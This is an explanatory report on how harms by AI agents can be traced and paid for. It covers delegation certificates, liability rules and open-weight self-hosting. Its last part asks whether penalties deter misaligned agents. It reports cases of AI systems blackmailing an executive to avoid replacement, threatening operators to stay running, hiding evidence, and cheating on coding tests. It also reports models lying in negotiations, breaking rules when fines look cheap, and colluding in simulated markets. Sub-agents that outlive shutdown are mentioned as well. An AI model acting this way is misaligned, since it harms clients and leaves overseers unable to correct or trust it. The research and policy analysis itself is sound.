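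According to one log entry, "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised a routing. This may not settle who was responsible, because that agent seems to have received prompts from both the Alexa device and MeshBoost and could have been working for either. MeshBoost says its AIs only relay what users provide.

The logs could fit either an honest mistake, in which an agent wrongly assumed that the contractor's network was open to the public, or a crime, in which a stranger used a GPT-7 instance and fifteen Qwen agents to trick a copy of Claude. The right person to penalise would be different in each case.

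### Recording a chain of permissions

A delegation certificate shows that a person or company authorised one agent. If that agent passes on part of its task, it can sign a narrower certificate for the next agent, which can do the same. A service that receives the last certificate can check every link back to the person or company that signed the first.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a format for these certificates. Each certificate can keep or reduce the permissions in the one before it, but it can't add a permission, raise a limit or last longer. It also contains a hash of the earlier certificate, so nobody can reattach it to one with broader permissions.

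Suppose the company in the running example asks its agent to tidy a client's database:

| Step | Who signs | Who receives the certificate | Permitted actions | Most records | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Agent A, its own agent | Read, edit, delete | 5,000 | 17:00 |
| 2 | Agent A | Agent B, which merges duplicates | Read, edit | 500 | 12:00 |
| 3 | Agent B | Agent C, which checks addresses | Read | 100 | 10:15 |

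At 10:05, agent C asks the database to delete a record and presents all three certificates. The database checks the signatures, dates, revocations and agent C's private key, as it would with a single certificate. It also checks that:

1. the first signature comes from a key that it already trusts;
2. each hash matches the certificate before it;
3. the chain is in order and no longer than the company allowed;
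4. no certificate goes beyond the one before it;
5. the deletion fits the last certificate.

The request fails the last check because agent C may only read. If agent B had written "delete" into agent C's certificate, the request would have failed the fourth check instead, since agent B never had that permission. If the company had limited the chain to three certificates, agent C couldn't have passed its work to anyone else.

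A list of who passed work to whom doesn't provide this protection by itself. OAuth can already record such a list, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording it doesn't narrow the permissions at each step. Asor notes that a service uses the earlier names in the list only as an audit record.

The checks also have to happen at the right time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with permission to spend $20,000. Partway through, its owner corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design to Asor's, avoids this by checking the whole chain again instead of relying on an earlier result.

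An agent with a narrow certificate can still do harm. Agent B could wrongly merge 500 records without breaking any rule. Asor's format also doesn't limit how many agents one agent can hire, so agent A could give a hundred agents permission to edit 500 records each. Together they could edit 50,000, ten times agent A's own limit, unless the database kept a running total.

When an agent from one company hires an agent from another, the record of the hire can be forged if only the hired side has to sign it. For example, a thief who steals an address-checking firm's key could sign a record stating that another company hired the firm's agent. The false record would pass every check and lead investigators to that company. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, prevent this by requiring both sides to sign. In their local test, a task took an average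 of 813 milliseconds with the signed evidence and 771 without it. Their method fails if the thief has both keys, if the two sides conspire, or if anyone can register as a new company without a check.

Prakash reports in *AIP* (2026) that a service can check a five-step chain in under a millisecond, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Agreement on a standard is further off, because Asor's design and Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026) are competing drafts by individuals, though Asor hopes to merge the two.

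### Where the record breaks

Investigators sometimes identify the agent that caused the harm but can't tell whom it was working for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this *principal attribution failure* and gives three causes:

- The agent used a shared account that belongs to many people or to nobody in particular.
- The agent serves several people, and the logs don't show whose task it was doing.
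- The agent has its own identity, but the company's records don't link that identity to an accountable person.

The report argues that companies could fix all of these problems with existing technology. Many haven't done so. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations ran agents through shared or generic accounts, 31% ran them under a human user's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identities, with some doing more than one. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all their environments. Strata benefits when companies worry about this, but the organisations had little reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses.

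An agent that delegates work might hand over its own token instead of signing a narrower certificate, and the log would then show the wrong agent. Tying each token to a private key makes this harder. But agent A's certificate stays valid after agent A delegates part of the work, so an attacker who takes over agent A still gets permission to delete 5,000 records.

A plain-language request from one agent to another may include nothing about what the sender is permitted to do. Suppose agent C, which can only read a database, asks another agent to remove forty duplicate records. If the other agent is allowed to delete records, it may comply, because developers generally don't train language models to question whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The database receives a valid certificate from the agent that deletes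 the records, and nothing in its log identifies agent C.

The user's original instruction can also get lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a main agent that summarises a task and gives a sub-agent only part of it. The sub-agent then uses a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. A service that receives the sub-agent's request can identify which system sent it but has no way to check whether the user wanted it.

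Deleting an agent can destroy the only record of what it did, as may have happened with the Qwen agents. A sub-agent can also keep running after the operator has shut down the agent that started it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a shutdown spread to every sub-agent, and that each agent stop after a fixed time if the shutdown signal never arrives.

Finally, each company usually keeps its own logs and can't see anyone else's. The same report suggests that companies use a shared identity system and sign the records of their own agents' actions. A signature makes it hard for the company to produce a different version of a record later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

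### How the losses add up

The company in the running example buys human checks only if investigators trace more than 37.5% of the harms to it. Suppose they can follow each step in a chain 80% of the time, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others:

| Steps | Share of harms traced | What the $30,000 checks save | Does the company buy them? | Reliability each step would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
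| 1 | 80% | $64,000 | Yes | 37.5% |
| 3 | 51% | $41,000 | Yes | 72% |
| 4 | 41% | $33,000 | Yes | 78% |
| 5 | 33% | $26,000 | No | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | $9,000 | No | 91% |

The company might therefore save money by making the chain longer. With four steps, its cheapest choice is to buy the checks, for a total expected cost of about $38,200 a year. If it added a fifth step and dropped the checks, the expected cost would fall to about $32,800. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users would prefer their agents to be hard to trace, because anyone who uses an agent risks being held liable for it.

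These figures are too pessimistic for a chain inside one company. If all the agents write to the same logging system, their records will tend to survive or be lost together, so investigators might trace close to 80% of harms however many agents were involved. The share they can trace falls fastest when work passes between companies with separate systems.

Certificates that travel with the request would also help investigators trace it through a chain of agents. If the client's database stored the whole chain of certificates, investigators would need only that copy and a record of who owned the first key. If each were available 80% of the time, independently of the other, investigators would succeed 64% of the time, whether the chain had three steps or ten.

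### Harm that comes only from the interaction

Who should pay may be unclear even with a complete record. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a case in which three agents, each from a different company, cause harm only by working together. No human chose that combination, because one agent selected the next while the agents were running.

Suppose the company's agent asks a billing firm's agent to find a client's inactive accounts. The billing agent marks every account without a recent invoice as "closed". A storage firm's agent then deletes the records of closed accounts to save space. Each agent works as its developer intended, but the client loses $1 million because the billing and storage firms use "closed" to mean different things.

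Under the *component parts* doctrine in product liability law, the maker of a sound part generally isn't liable just because someone else built it into a dangerous product. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine assumes the parts are fixed and chosen in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the company's agent had "assembled" a product from parts it never selected. If the court decided the developer hadn't, the client might have no manufacturer to sue.

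Srinivasan also doubts that the rule making employers pay for their employees' wrongs would work, because it needs a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. This overstates the difficulty, since employers often pay for acts they never authorised. The bigger problem is that the company doesn't control the storage firm's agent and may never have heard of it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that hiring an independent contractor doesn't trigger this kind of liability, and that courts look at the contract and at who was in control. The client could still argue that the company was negligent in supervising an agent that was free to hire others.

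California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which of the three companies loses that defence. Its wording seems broad enough to cover all three, but it doesn't specify how to divide the damages among them.

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the "provider" of an AI system and its "deployer". Srinivasan argues that this division stops working when a running agent calls on another company's tool. Responsibility is then spread across model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers, none of which can see the whole chain. Even if these roles were clear, the client would need some other law to claim compensation, because the Act mainly sets safety duties.

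### Three rules for dividing the bill

Suppose either the company's human checks, at $30,000 a year, or a confirmation request from the storage firm, at $5,000, would cut the chance of the loss from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that liability is strict, investigators can identify all three companies, and each can pay:

| Rule | Does the client recover its loss? | Who takes a precaution? | Precautions plus remaining harm |
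|---|---|---|---|
| The first principal pays for everything downstream | Yes, from the company | The company | $50,000 |
| Each operator pays only for the part of the harm shown to be its own agent's | Probably not | Nobody | $100,000 |
| All are jointly liable and then split the cost equally | Yes, from any of them | The storage firm | $25,000 |

**The first principal pays.** This rule gives the client a single defendant, but Gabison and Xian object that it gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents. The company could pay the storage firm to ask for confirmation, which would be far cheaper than human checks. But it would have to know in advance which firms its agent might hire, perhaps by restricting the agent to an approved list. The rule would be harsh on the householder in the home-network story, who tapped a phone once, could do little to prevent the harm, and would be liable for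 every agent involved.

**Each operator pays for the damage its own agent causes.** This is fair when the logs show that one agent made an obvious mistake. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes looking for where the work departed from what the user had authorised, which would often identify that agent. This test helps less with the deleted records, because the mistake was a mismatch between two agents. Removing either agent would have prevented the whole loss, so neither caused a separate share of the damage.

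**All are jointly liable.** Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on this rule when they can't separate the causes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends it for indivisible harm caused by two or more parties who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon provide precedents, since they keep joint liability for some environmental harm even though they generally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share. The proposal wouldn't help the client if all three companies had been careful.

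Joint liability also deters less as more companies join the chain. The storage firm's confirmation request prevents $80,000 of expected harm, but if *n* companies split the liability equally, the firm saves only $80,000 ÷ *n*. The request costs $5,000, so the firm would make it only if there were fewer than sixteen companies.

The best argument for joint liability is that the client has to find only one of the companies. The client should be able to identify the storage firm from its own database log, and the storage firm then has to find the others or bear the whole loss. That gives the storage firm a good reason to turn away agents that don't carry a traceable chain of certificates. But a firm with money may also turn away agents from small companies, because it would have to cover their shares if they went bankrupt.

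Srinivasan leaves open the choice between joint liability and dividing the cost by fault. She also suggests presuming that the developer of the *orchestrating agent*, which hands out the work, is mainly responsible unless that developer shows otherwise. She would pair any of these rules with a verifiable identity for every agent and a mandatory record of each handoff, including the instructions, the output and the developer.

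The presumption is promising because that developer can limit which agents its agent hires and make it keep logs, which the developer would need to defend itself. But the presumption requires a clear orchestrator, and the home-network story doesn't have one. Claude started the copies, the Alexa device coordinated them, and MeshBoost may also have been sending instructions.

Some harm may come from many agents interacting rather than from a chain of them. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where an agent picks up harmful strategies from thousands of others, so no single principal's choices explain what it did. It suggests asking whether the platform's operator was careless to allow unmoderated interaction. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) looks to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole instead of its individual employees. That works for a group that already has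 a legal identity and some money. A group of agents that formed an hour ago has neither, so the platform's operator may be the only party a victim can find.

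## Open-weight models run without a provider

Investigators looking for the operator of a harmful AI agent can often start with the company that runs the model, because it has the customer's account and a log of what the agent did. Some agents run without such a company because they use an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An operator who has a copy can run an agent without the developer's permission or knowledge.

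### What disappears and what remains

A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can check a customer's identity, log each session, suspend the account and attach an identifier to each agent instance. An operator that runs an open-weight model itself can still give its agent an identifier, but nobody requires it to. A court order to the provider might have identified the owner of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, but when the operator runs the model itself, no provider has an account to disclose.

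Other companies still have records, depending on where the model runs:

| Where the agent's model runs | Who may know the operator | What they can have on record | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | The developer | The account, instructions and actions | The developer |
| On a service that runs open-weight models for customers | That service | The account, and perhaps the instructions | That service, though the operator can take the same model elsewhere |
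| On a rented machine | The hosting company | Payments, network addresses and the machine's traffic | The hosting company |
| On the operator's own computer | The internet provider | A subscriber's name and connection times | The internet provider |

The websites and banks that the agent uses also keep records in all four cases, and can close its accounts.

Many operators have good reasons to run a model themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not changing. But leaving the provider can also save a careless operator money. Suppose investigators trace half of the harm when the company in the running example uses a provider, but only a fifth when it rents a machine. With a provider, the company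 buys the human checks and expects to spend $40,000 a year in total. If it rents a machine and drops the checks, it expects to spend $20,000. The move saves the company money unless the open-weight model's worse performance costs it at least $20,000 a year.

### How far open-weight models lag

People who use an open-weight model give up fairly little capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model overall wasn't significantly better than that day's leading open-weight model.

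That is a lenient test, because two models can differ without the difference being statistically significant. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

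AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. Both findings can be true, because a model can match the best from February and still be well behind the best from June. A newer estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October, put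 the hacking gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

A lag of about half a year gives defenders some time to prepare, but the older abilities can still do harm. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. An agent running on an older model can also delete a client's records by mistake.

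Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

### Customer checks by hosting companies

The most capable open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home, so many operators rent it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that the US government require computing providers to verify their largest customers and report high-risk ones. A provider can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government can't easily take back a chip once it has been sold.

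Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with people training powerful new models, and they wanted a computing-power threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Running one agent on a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so their scheme would miss most self-hosted agents unless the government greatly lowered the threshold.

The US Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was broader in one respect, because it would have made American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers, whatever they were doing. The executive order behind it called for records of each customer's name, address, source of payment, email, phone number and network addresses, according to the law firm Wiley's *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software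 and Remote Computing Services*. The draft would also have covered proxy services, which hide where a user's traffic comes from, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

The draft seems to have stalled. The department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed it as a proposal under consideration. According to The Record, cloud companies had objected that the checks would be expensive and that skilled hackers would pass them with fake identities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes that look for signs of abuse.

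US policy has since concentrated on stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, including through data centres in other countries, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The rule does little about an American who rents an ordinary machine to run an agent. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but wouldn't require them to (IANS (2026), *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

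Better identity checks on hosting customers could still help investigators. Suppose investigators can follow an agent to its hosting company 60% of the time, and half of the host's records name the real customer. They then trace 30% of the harm, and the company in the running example skips the human checks. If identity checks made 80% of the records accurate, investigators would trace 48% of the harm, and the company would pay for the human checks. At least 62.5% of the records must be accurate for the company to do so.

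Accurate records can still name the wrong person, as they would have when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an unrelated customer's rented machine.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* objects that broad checks would discourage legitimate security research, because regulators can't easily separate dangerous work from routine work. It proposes first trying higher penalties, more enforcement funding and better security. The concern about research is reasonable, but higher penalties are a poor substitute for identity checks because they don't deter an operator that expects not to be found.

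### Refusing service to agents without a principal

A fine works only if somebody finds the operator and the operator can pay. A bank can refuse an agent's payment even if the operator is anonymous, bankrupt, abroad or dead, because the agent needs the bank to make the payment. As Chan and colleagues argue, limiting what an agent can interact with also limits the harm it can do.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends that a service check the operator's signature and the person's permission before an agent does anything important, and turn the agent away if either is missing. The service should also apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the person again for approval before an unusual or irreversible step.

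A service can also let an agent do some things and not others. Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (2026) describes a commercial product for this. A bank could use it to let agents view balances and pay approved billers but require a further check for a new payee. If an agent asks for something beyond its permission, the person behind it has to take a selfie. These are the vendor's examples of possible uses, and they don't show how much fraud the product prevents.

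Services that refuse unidentified agents can also give operators a reason to identify themselves, but only if refusal is widespread. Suppose the company's agent earns $60,000 a year. If the company identifies itself and victims trace every harm, it keeps $10,000 after paying for human checks and the remaining damage. If it stays unidentified and nobody can trace it, it keeps the full $60,000. Services would have to turn away more than five-sixths of the agent's business for the company to earn more by identifying itself.

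If victims could trace a quarter of the harm anyway, and the harm fell in proportion to the agent's business, that share would drop to about 71%, which is still high. But a single refusal can prevent a particular harm. If the client's database rejects agents without a principal, an unidentified agent can't delete the records through the database's normal commands, even if other services accept the agent.

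### Where refusal fails

Loosemore notes that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where they may look like an ordinary logged-in user to a service. In a survey by the identity company Regula, 44% of cryptocurrency firms reported AI-assisted or automated activity among people going through identity checks, compared with 31% of firms in other sectors (Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*). As Regula acknowledges, much of this activity may be legitimate, since an agent can fill in a form for its owner.

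For this reason, the service's own limits matter most. A bank that asks for fresh approval before any large payment to a new payee doesn't need to know whether a person or a program is making it. The approval has to come through something the agent can't control, or the agent could approve its own payment.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An operator who runs an agent on a home computer doesn't need a hosting company, so no host can refuse the operator or suspend the agent. The agent's traffic comes from an ordinary household connection, though banks and websites can still turn it away.

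Foreign hosts are a problem for similar reasons. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that US regulators have little control over who uses cloud services based abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give them more, and JPMorgan analysts think enforcing it could require Asian cloud providers to verify their customers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The target is again Chinese access to restricted chips, so a host with older chips might not have to verify anyone.

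Some services also make money by accepting everyone. A host can charge extra for ignoring complaints, and a forum paid by advertisers may welcome any traffic that looks human. Payment networks and banks could pressure such a service by refusing to handle its money. Such a refusal is easier to justify for a host that repeatedly ignores reports of attacks than for a forum that lets people post under nicknames.

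None of this stops an agent that breaks in, because it doesn't ask the victim for a service that the victim could refuse. The attacking machine's host, if it has one, might notice and shut it down.

### Whether the company that released the weights should pay

When an agent's operator can't be found, the company that released its model may be the only identifiable party able to pay compensation. That company also chose to release the weights. AISI explains that once weights are public, a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It is reasonable to expect a company that knows this to test a model before releasing it.

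The objection is that the developer can't see who uses the model and may earn nothing from them. Suppose the developer in the earlier example gives its model to 1,000 operators instead of selling it, and none of them runs human checks. The $5 million safety fix still prevents $60 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth making. Under strict liability, the developer would also owe an expected $40 million a year for the remaining harm. With no sales to cover that, it probably wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing after making the fix, if a reasonable developer would have done no more.

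The fix helps with accidents because a careless operator has no reason to remove it, but a criminal does. Against deliberate misuse, the developer's only reliable precaution may be to delay the release or keep the weights private, which would also keep the model from everyone who would use it well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast.

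Negligence seems the better rule for ordinary models, because it gives developers a reason to test their models without making them liable for all harm caused by anyone who downloads them. For models that are very good at hacking, waiting for a lawsuit is risky, since nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers of such models confidentially notify a regulator and assess the risks before release, according to Biometric Update. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open-weight models so far.

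Current law also has gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the model. The developers of GLM and DeepSeek are Chinese, so a client who won a case against them in an American court might struggle to collect.

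### Agents that have lost their owner

An agent that pays its own bills can keep running without an owner. Fagan imagines a newsletter that a program writes, sends out and charges for. If the record of who owned the program were lost, it would carry on as before. The owner might have died, disappeared or given it up on purpose, perhaps to avoid tax.

When an agent's owner dies, the estate would normally take over the agent along with any debts, but the heirs may not know the agent exists. If the owner deliberately abandons the agent, a court hearing a claim for damages has good reason to disregard the abandonment, because the owner still chose to launch the agent. Otherwise, an owner could avoid liability by disowning an agent the day before it did something dangerous.

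Agents can also create other agents without being told to. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, thinks nobody owns these. Fagan would usually give them to the owner of whatever they came from, if that can be traced. He would apply *accession*, an old property rule that the owner of a thing also owns what grows out of it. If the origin can't be traced but the software is on a machine that only one person or company uses, he would give it to that user.

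That rule would be useful if it let them delete the agent, but harsh if it made them pay for what the agent had already done. For example, a hospital that finds a stranger's agent has copied itself onto one of its servers should be able to delete the copy without becoming liable for any harm the agent has caused.

For a victim, stopping an ownerless agent is more urgent than deciding who owns it. An agent with $12,000 that spends $1,000 a month on a rented machine could run for a year after its owner's death. If the host required confirmation from a living person every 90 days and shut the machine down without it, the agent would last at most three months. On a home computer, the agent could run until somebody turned the computer off.

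### How to test whether refusal works

Researchers could adapt the study in which fictitious consultants tried to buy shell companies. They would send the same self-hosted agent to several hundred services whose owners had agreed to be tested at unannounced times. The agent would sometimes carry a valid certificate, sometimes admit to having none, and sometimes pose as a person. If services turned the agent away 90% of the time when it admitted to having no certificate, but only 10% of the time when it posed as a person, they would mostly be penalizing honesty.

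Admission rates don't show whether refusal reduces harm. To test this, a bank could require fresh approval for new payees on a random half of its accounts, then compare the money lost to fraud on each half. It would also need to count the lawful payments that customers abandoned and check with other banks whether the fraud had moved to them.

The useful figures for hosting companies are how long they take to shut down a harmful agent after a complaint and how soon the same operator reappears elsewhere. A host that acts within an hour achieves little if the operator can start another copy on a different host in ten minutes. Incident reports should also record whether a provider was running the model. Without that, nobody can tell how much harm comes from self-hosted agents, or whether stricter checks by providers are driving operators to run models themselves.

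## Whether a penalty on the operator deters a misaligned agent

Suppose investigators trace every harm to the right company, and every company can pay. The company in the running example then buys the human checks, because they cost $30,000 a year and save it $80,000. But its AI agent may not have changed. If deleting a client's records helps the agent finish a task, it may still try to delete them, and the employee who approves its commands has to catch the attempt.

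A penalty on the operator can reduce harm in two ways. The agent may refrain from harm because of the penalty, which is *deterrence*, or the penalty may lead the operator to monitor, restrict, retrain or stop the agent, which is *prevention*. The difference matters most for a *misaligned agent*, which pursues goals that its developer and operator didn't intend and may not care what happens to either of them.

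### The agent's choice

Suppose the company's agent has to tidy a client's database. Deleting every record that it can't match would save it some sorting but cost the client $1,000,000. An agent that weighs up the consequences takes this shortcut if

gain > *w* × *S* + *d* × *k*.

*S* is the penalty on the operator, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to each dollar its operator loses. *d* is the chance that the operator reacts against the agent, for example by shutting it down, and *k* is how much that reaction would set back the agent's goal. The gain and *k* are both measured in dollars' worth of progress towards the goal. Real agents may not calculate like this, but the formula helps identify which ones a penalty could influence.

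If the shortcut is worth $2,000 to the agent and the company would have to pay the full $1,000,000:

| Agent | *w* | *d* | *k* | *w* × *S* + *d* × *k* | Does it take the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly loyal | 0.01 | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | No |
| Indifferent, with a long-term goal | 0 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |
| The same, but expects the company not to notice | 0 | 0.05 | $10,000 | $500 | Yes |
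| Indifferent, and ends with its task | 0 | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | Yes |

A penalty this large deters an agent with even slight loyalty to its operator (any *w* above 0.002). But an agent that wants to spare its operator a penalty also has a reason to hide the evidence. It might break the law on purpose if the operator would gain more than the expected penalty.

The penalty has no direct effect on an indifferent agent with a long-term goal, but it can have an indirect one, because a company that faces a $1,000,000 bill watches its agent more closely. If that raised *d* from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent's expected cost would rise from $1,000 to $5,000, and it would stop taking the shortcut.

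No penalty on the operator is large enough to deter an indifferent agent that stops running when its task is done. Shutting down an agent that has already finished takes nothing from it, so the result would be the same even if *S* were $1 billion. The agent that hacked a server to book its user a class may have been this kind of agent.

The agent's estimate of the chance that the harm will be traced also matters, even if tracing is perfect. A slightly loyal agent that put this chance at 10% would expect a cost of only $1,000 and would take the shortcut. An agent might underestimate the chance because its training data ended before the tracing system began.

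An agent could also use the penalty against its operator by threatening to delete the client's records unless the operator left it running. An operator that would have to pay $1,000,000 for the deletion would have a reason to accept any demand that cost less. A larger penalty could then make the operator slower to shut the agent down. Backups that the agent can't reach would remove much of this leverage. Threatening to reveal past harm wouldn't work under perfect tracing, because investigators would find the harm anyway.

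### Penalties and threats aimed at the agent

The best-known example of agents making threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which tested 16 models in simulated companies. In one test, the model managed a company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they used the affair as leverage rather than the company's legal liability.

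In a more recent experiment, a threat of shutdown, meant as pressure to succeed, didn't reliably change how often models cheated on coding tasks. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution had to fail that test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of 120 attempts, while two Claude models never did. The experiment doesn't show that newer models have stopped blackmailing people, because nobody in it had a secret for them to use.

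Ozer and Nti also told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fell from 97% to 75%, but the effect across all the models could have been chance. Adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests worked better, and none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions, which an operator can easily fix.

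Agents respond more clearly when a penalty is deducted from their own score. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over 100 tokens. Each agent told the other how much it valued the tokens, and its share depended on that figure, so it could gain by exaggerating. In some games, an agent lost 80 or 250 points for lying. Five of the six models lied less as the penalty rose, but Llama barely responded.

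In that game, the agents knew the penalty and the rules applied it every time, so the game was close to a best case for deterrence. The result is also weak evidence of how the same models would behave elsewhere. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks and found almost no relationship between the rankings.

Punishment can fail even when agents see it often. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports games in which agents could pay to punish one another for contributing too little to a shared pot. Contributions fell, although punishment usually raises them among people. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls, but low contributions could have provoked the punishment rather than resulted from it.

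### Fines on the agent's company

The closest test of *w* gave agents a choice between saving their company money and obeying a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models each act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation called for a certified supplier, but the cheapest one charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800.

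When the instructions stated the rule firmly and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's fell from 100% to 48%, but five models still complied every time. When the instructions said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

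Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra time. Gemini 3 Flash likewise broke the rule when doing so looked cheap for the company and obeyed it when breaking it looked expensive. A large fine could deter an agent like this, but a small one could make it more likely to break the rule than if there were no fine.

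The experiment can't separate the effect of the size of the fine from that of the chance of an audit, because both changed together. The agents also only recommended a supplier in a chat, and most of the models had openly available weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial agents. But the amount of enforcement that an agent is told about clearly affects compliance in some models. Under a weak fine, news that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

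Other pressures could easily outweigh the fine. When the rule was worded mildly, the fine was small and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model followed the rule more than 9% of the time. An operator could send rushed orders to a person instead, but this again prevents violations rather than deterring the agent.

### Fines in simulated markets

Researchers have also tested whether fines stop agents from *colluding*, which means keeping prices high or dividing up customers instead of competing. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two firms sold two products and a language model decided how much each firm produced. The firms often divided the market by each specialising in one product.

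In some runs, a program watched for collusion and issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and temporary suspensions. A firm has no reason to collude if the chance of a sanction times the sanction's size equals or exceeds the extra profit from colluding.

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% under the program, while a written ban without sanctions reduced it only to 44%. However, the program fined the same signs of collusion that the study used to measure it, so the agents could have learned to avoid those signs while still competing weakly. Total profits fell by only about 16%, and part of that fall probably came from the fines. The program also sent the agents regular notices about how to regain good standing, so the fines alone may not explain the drop in collusion.

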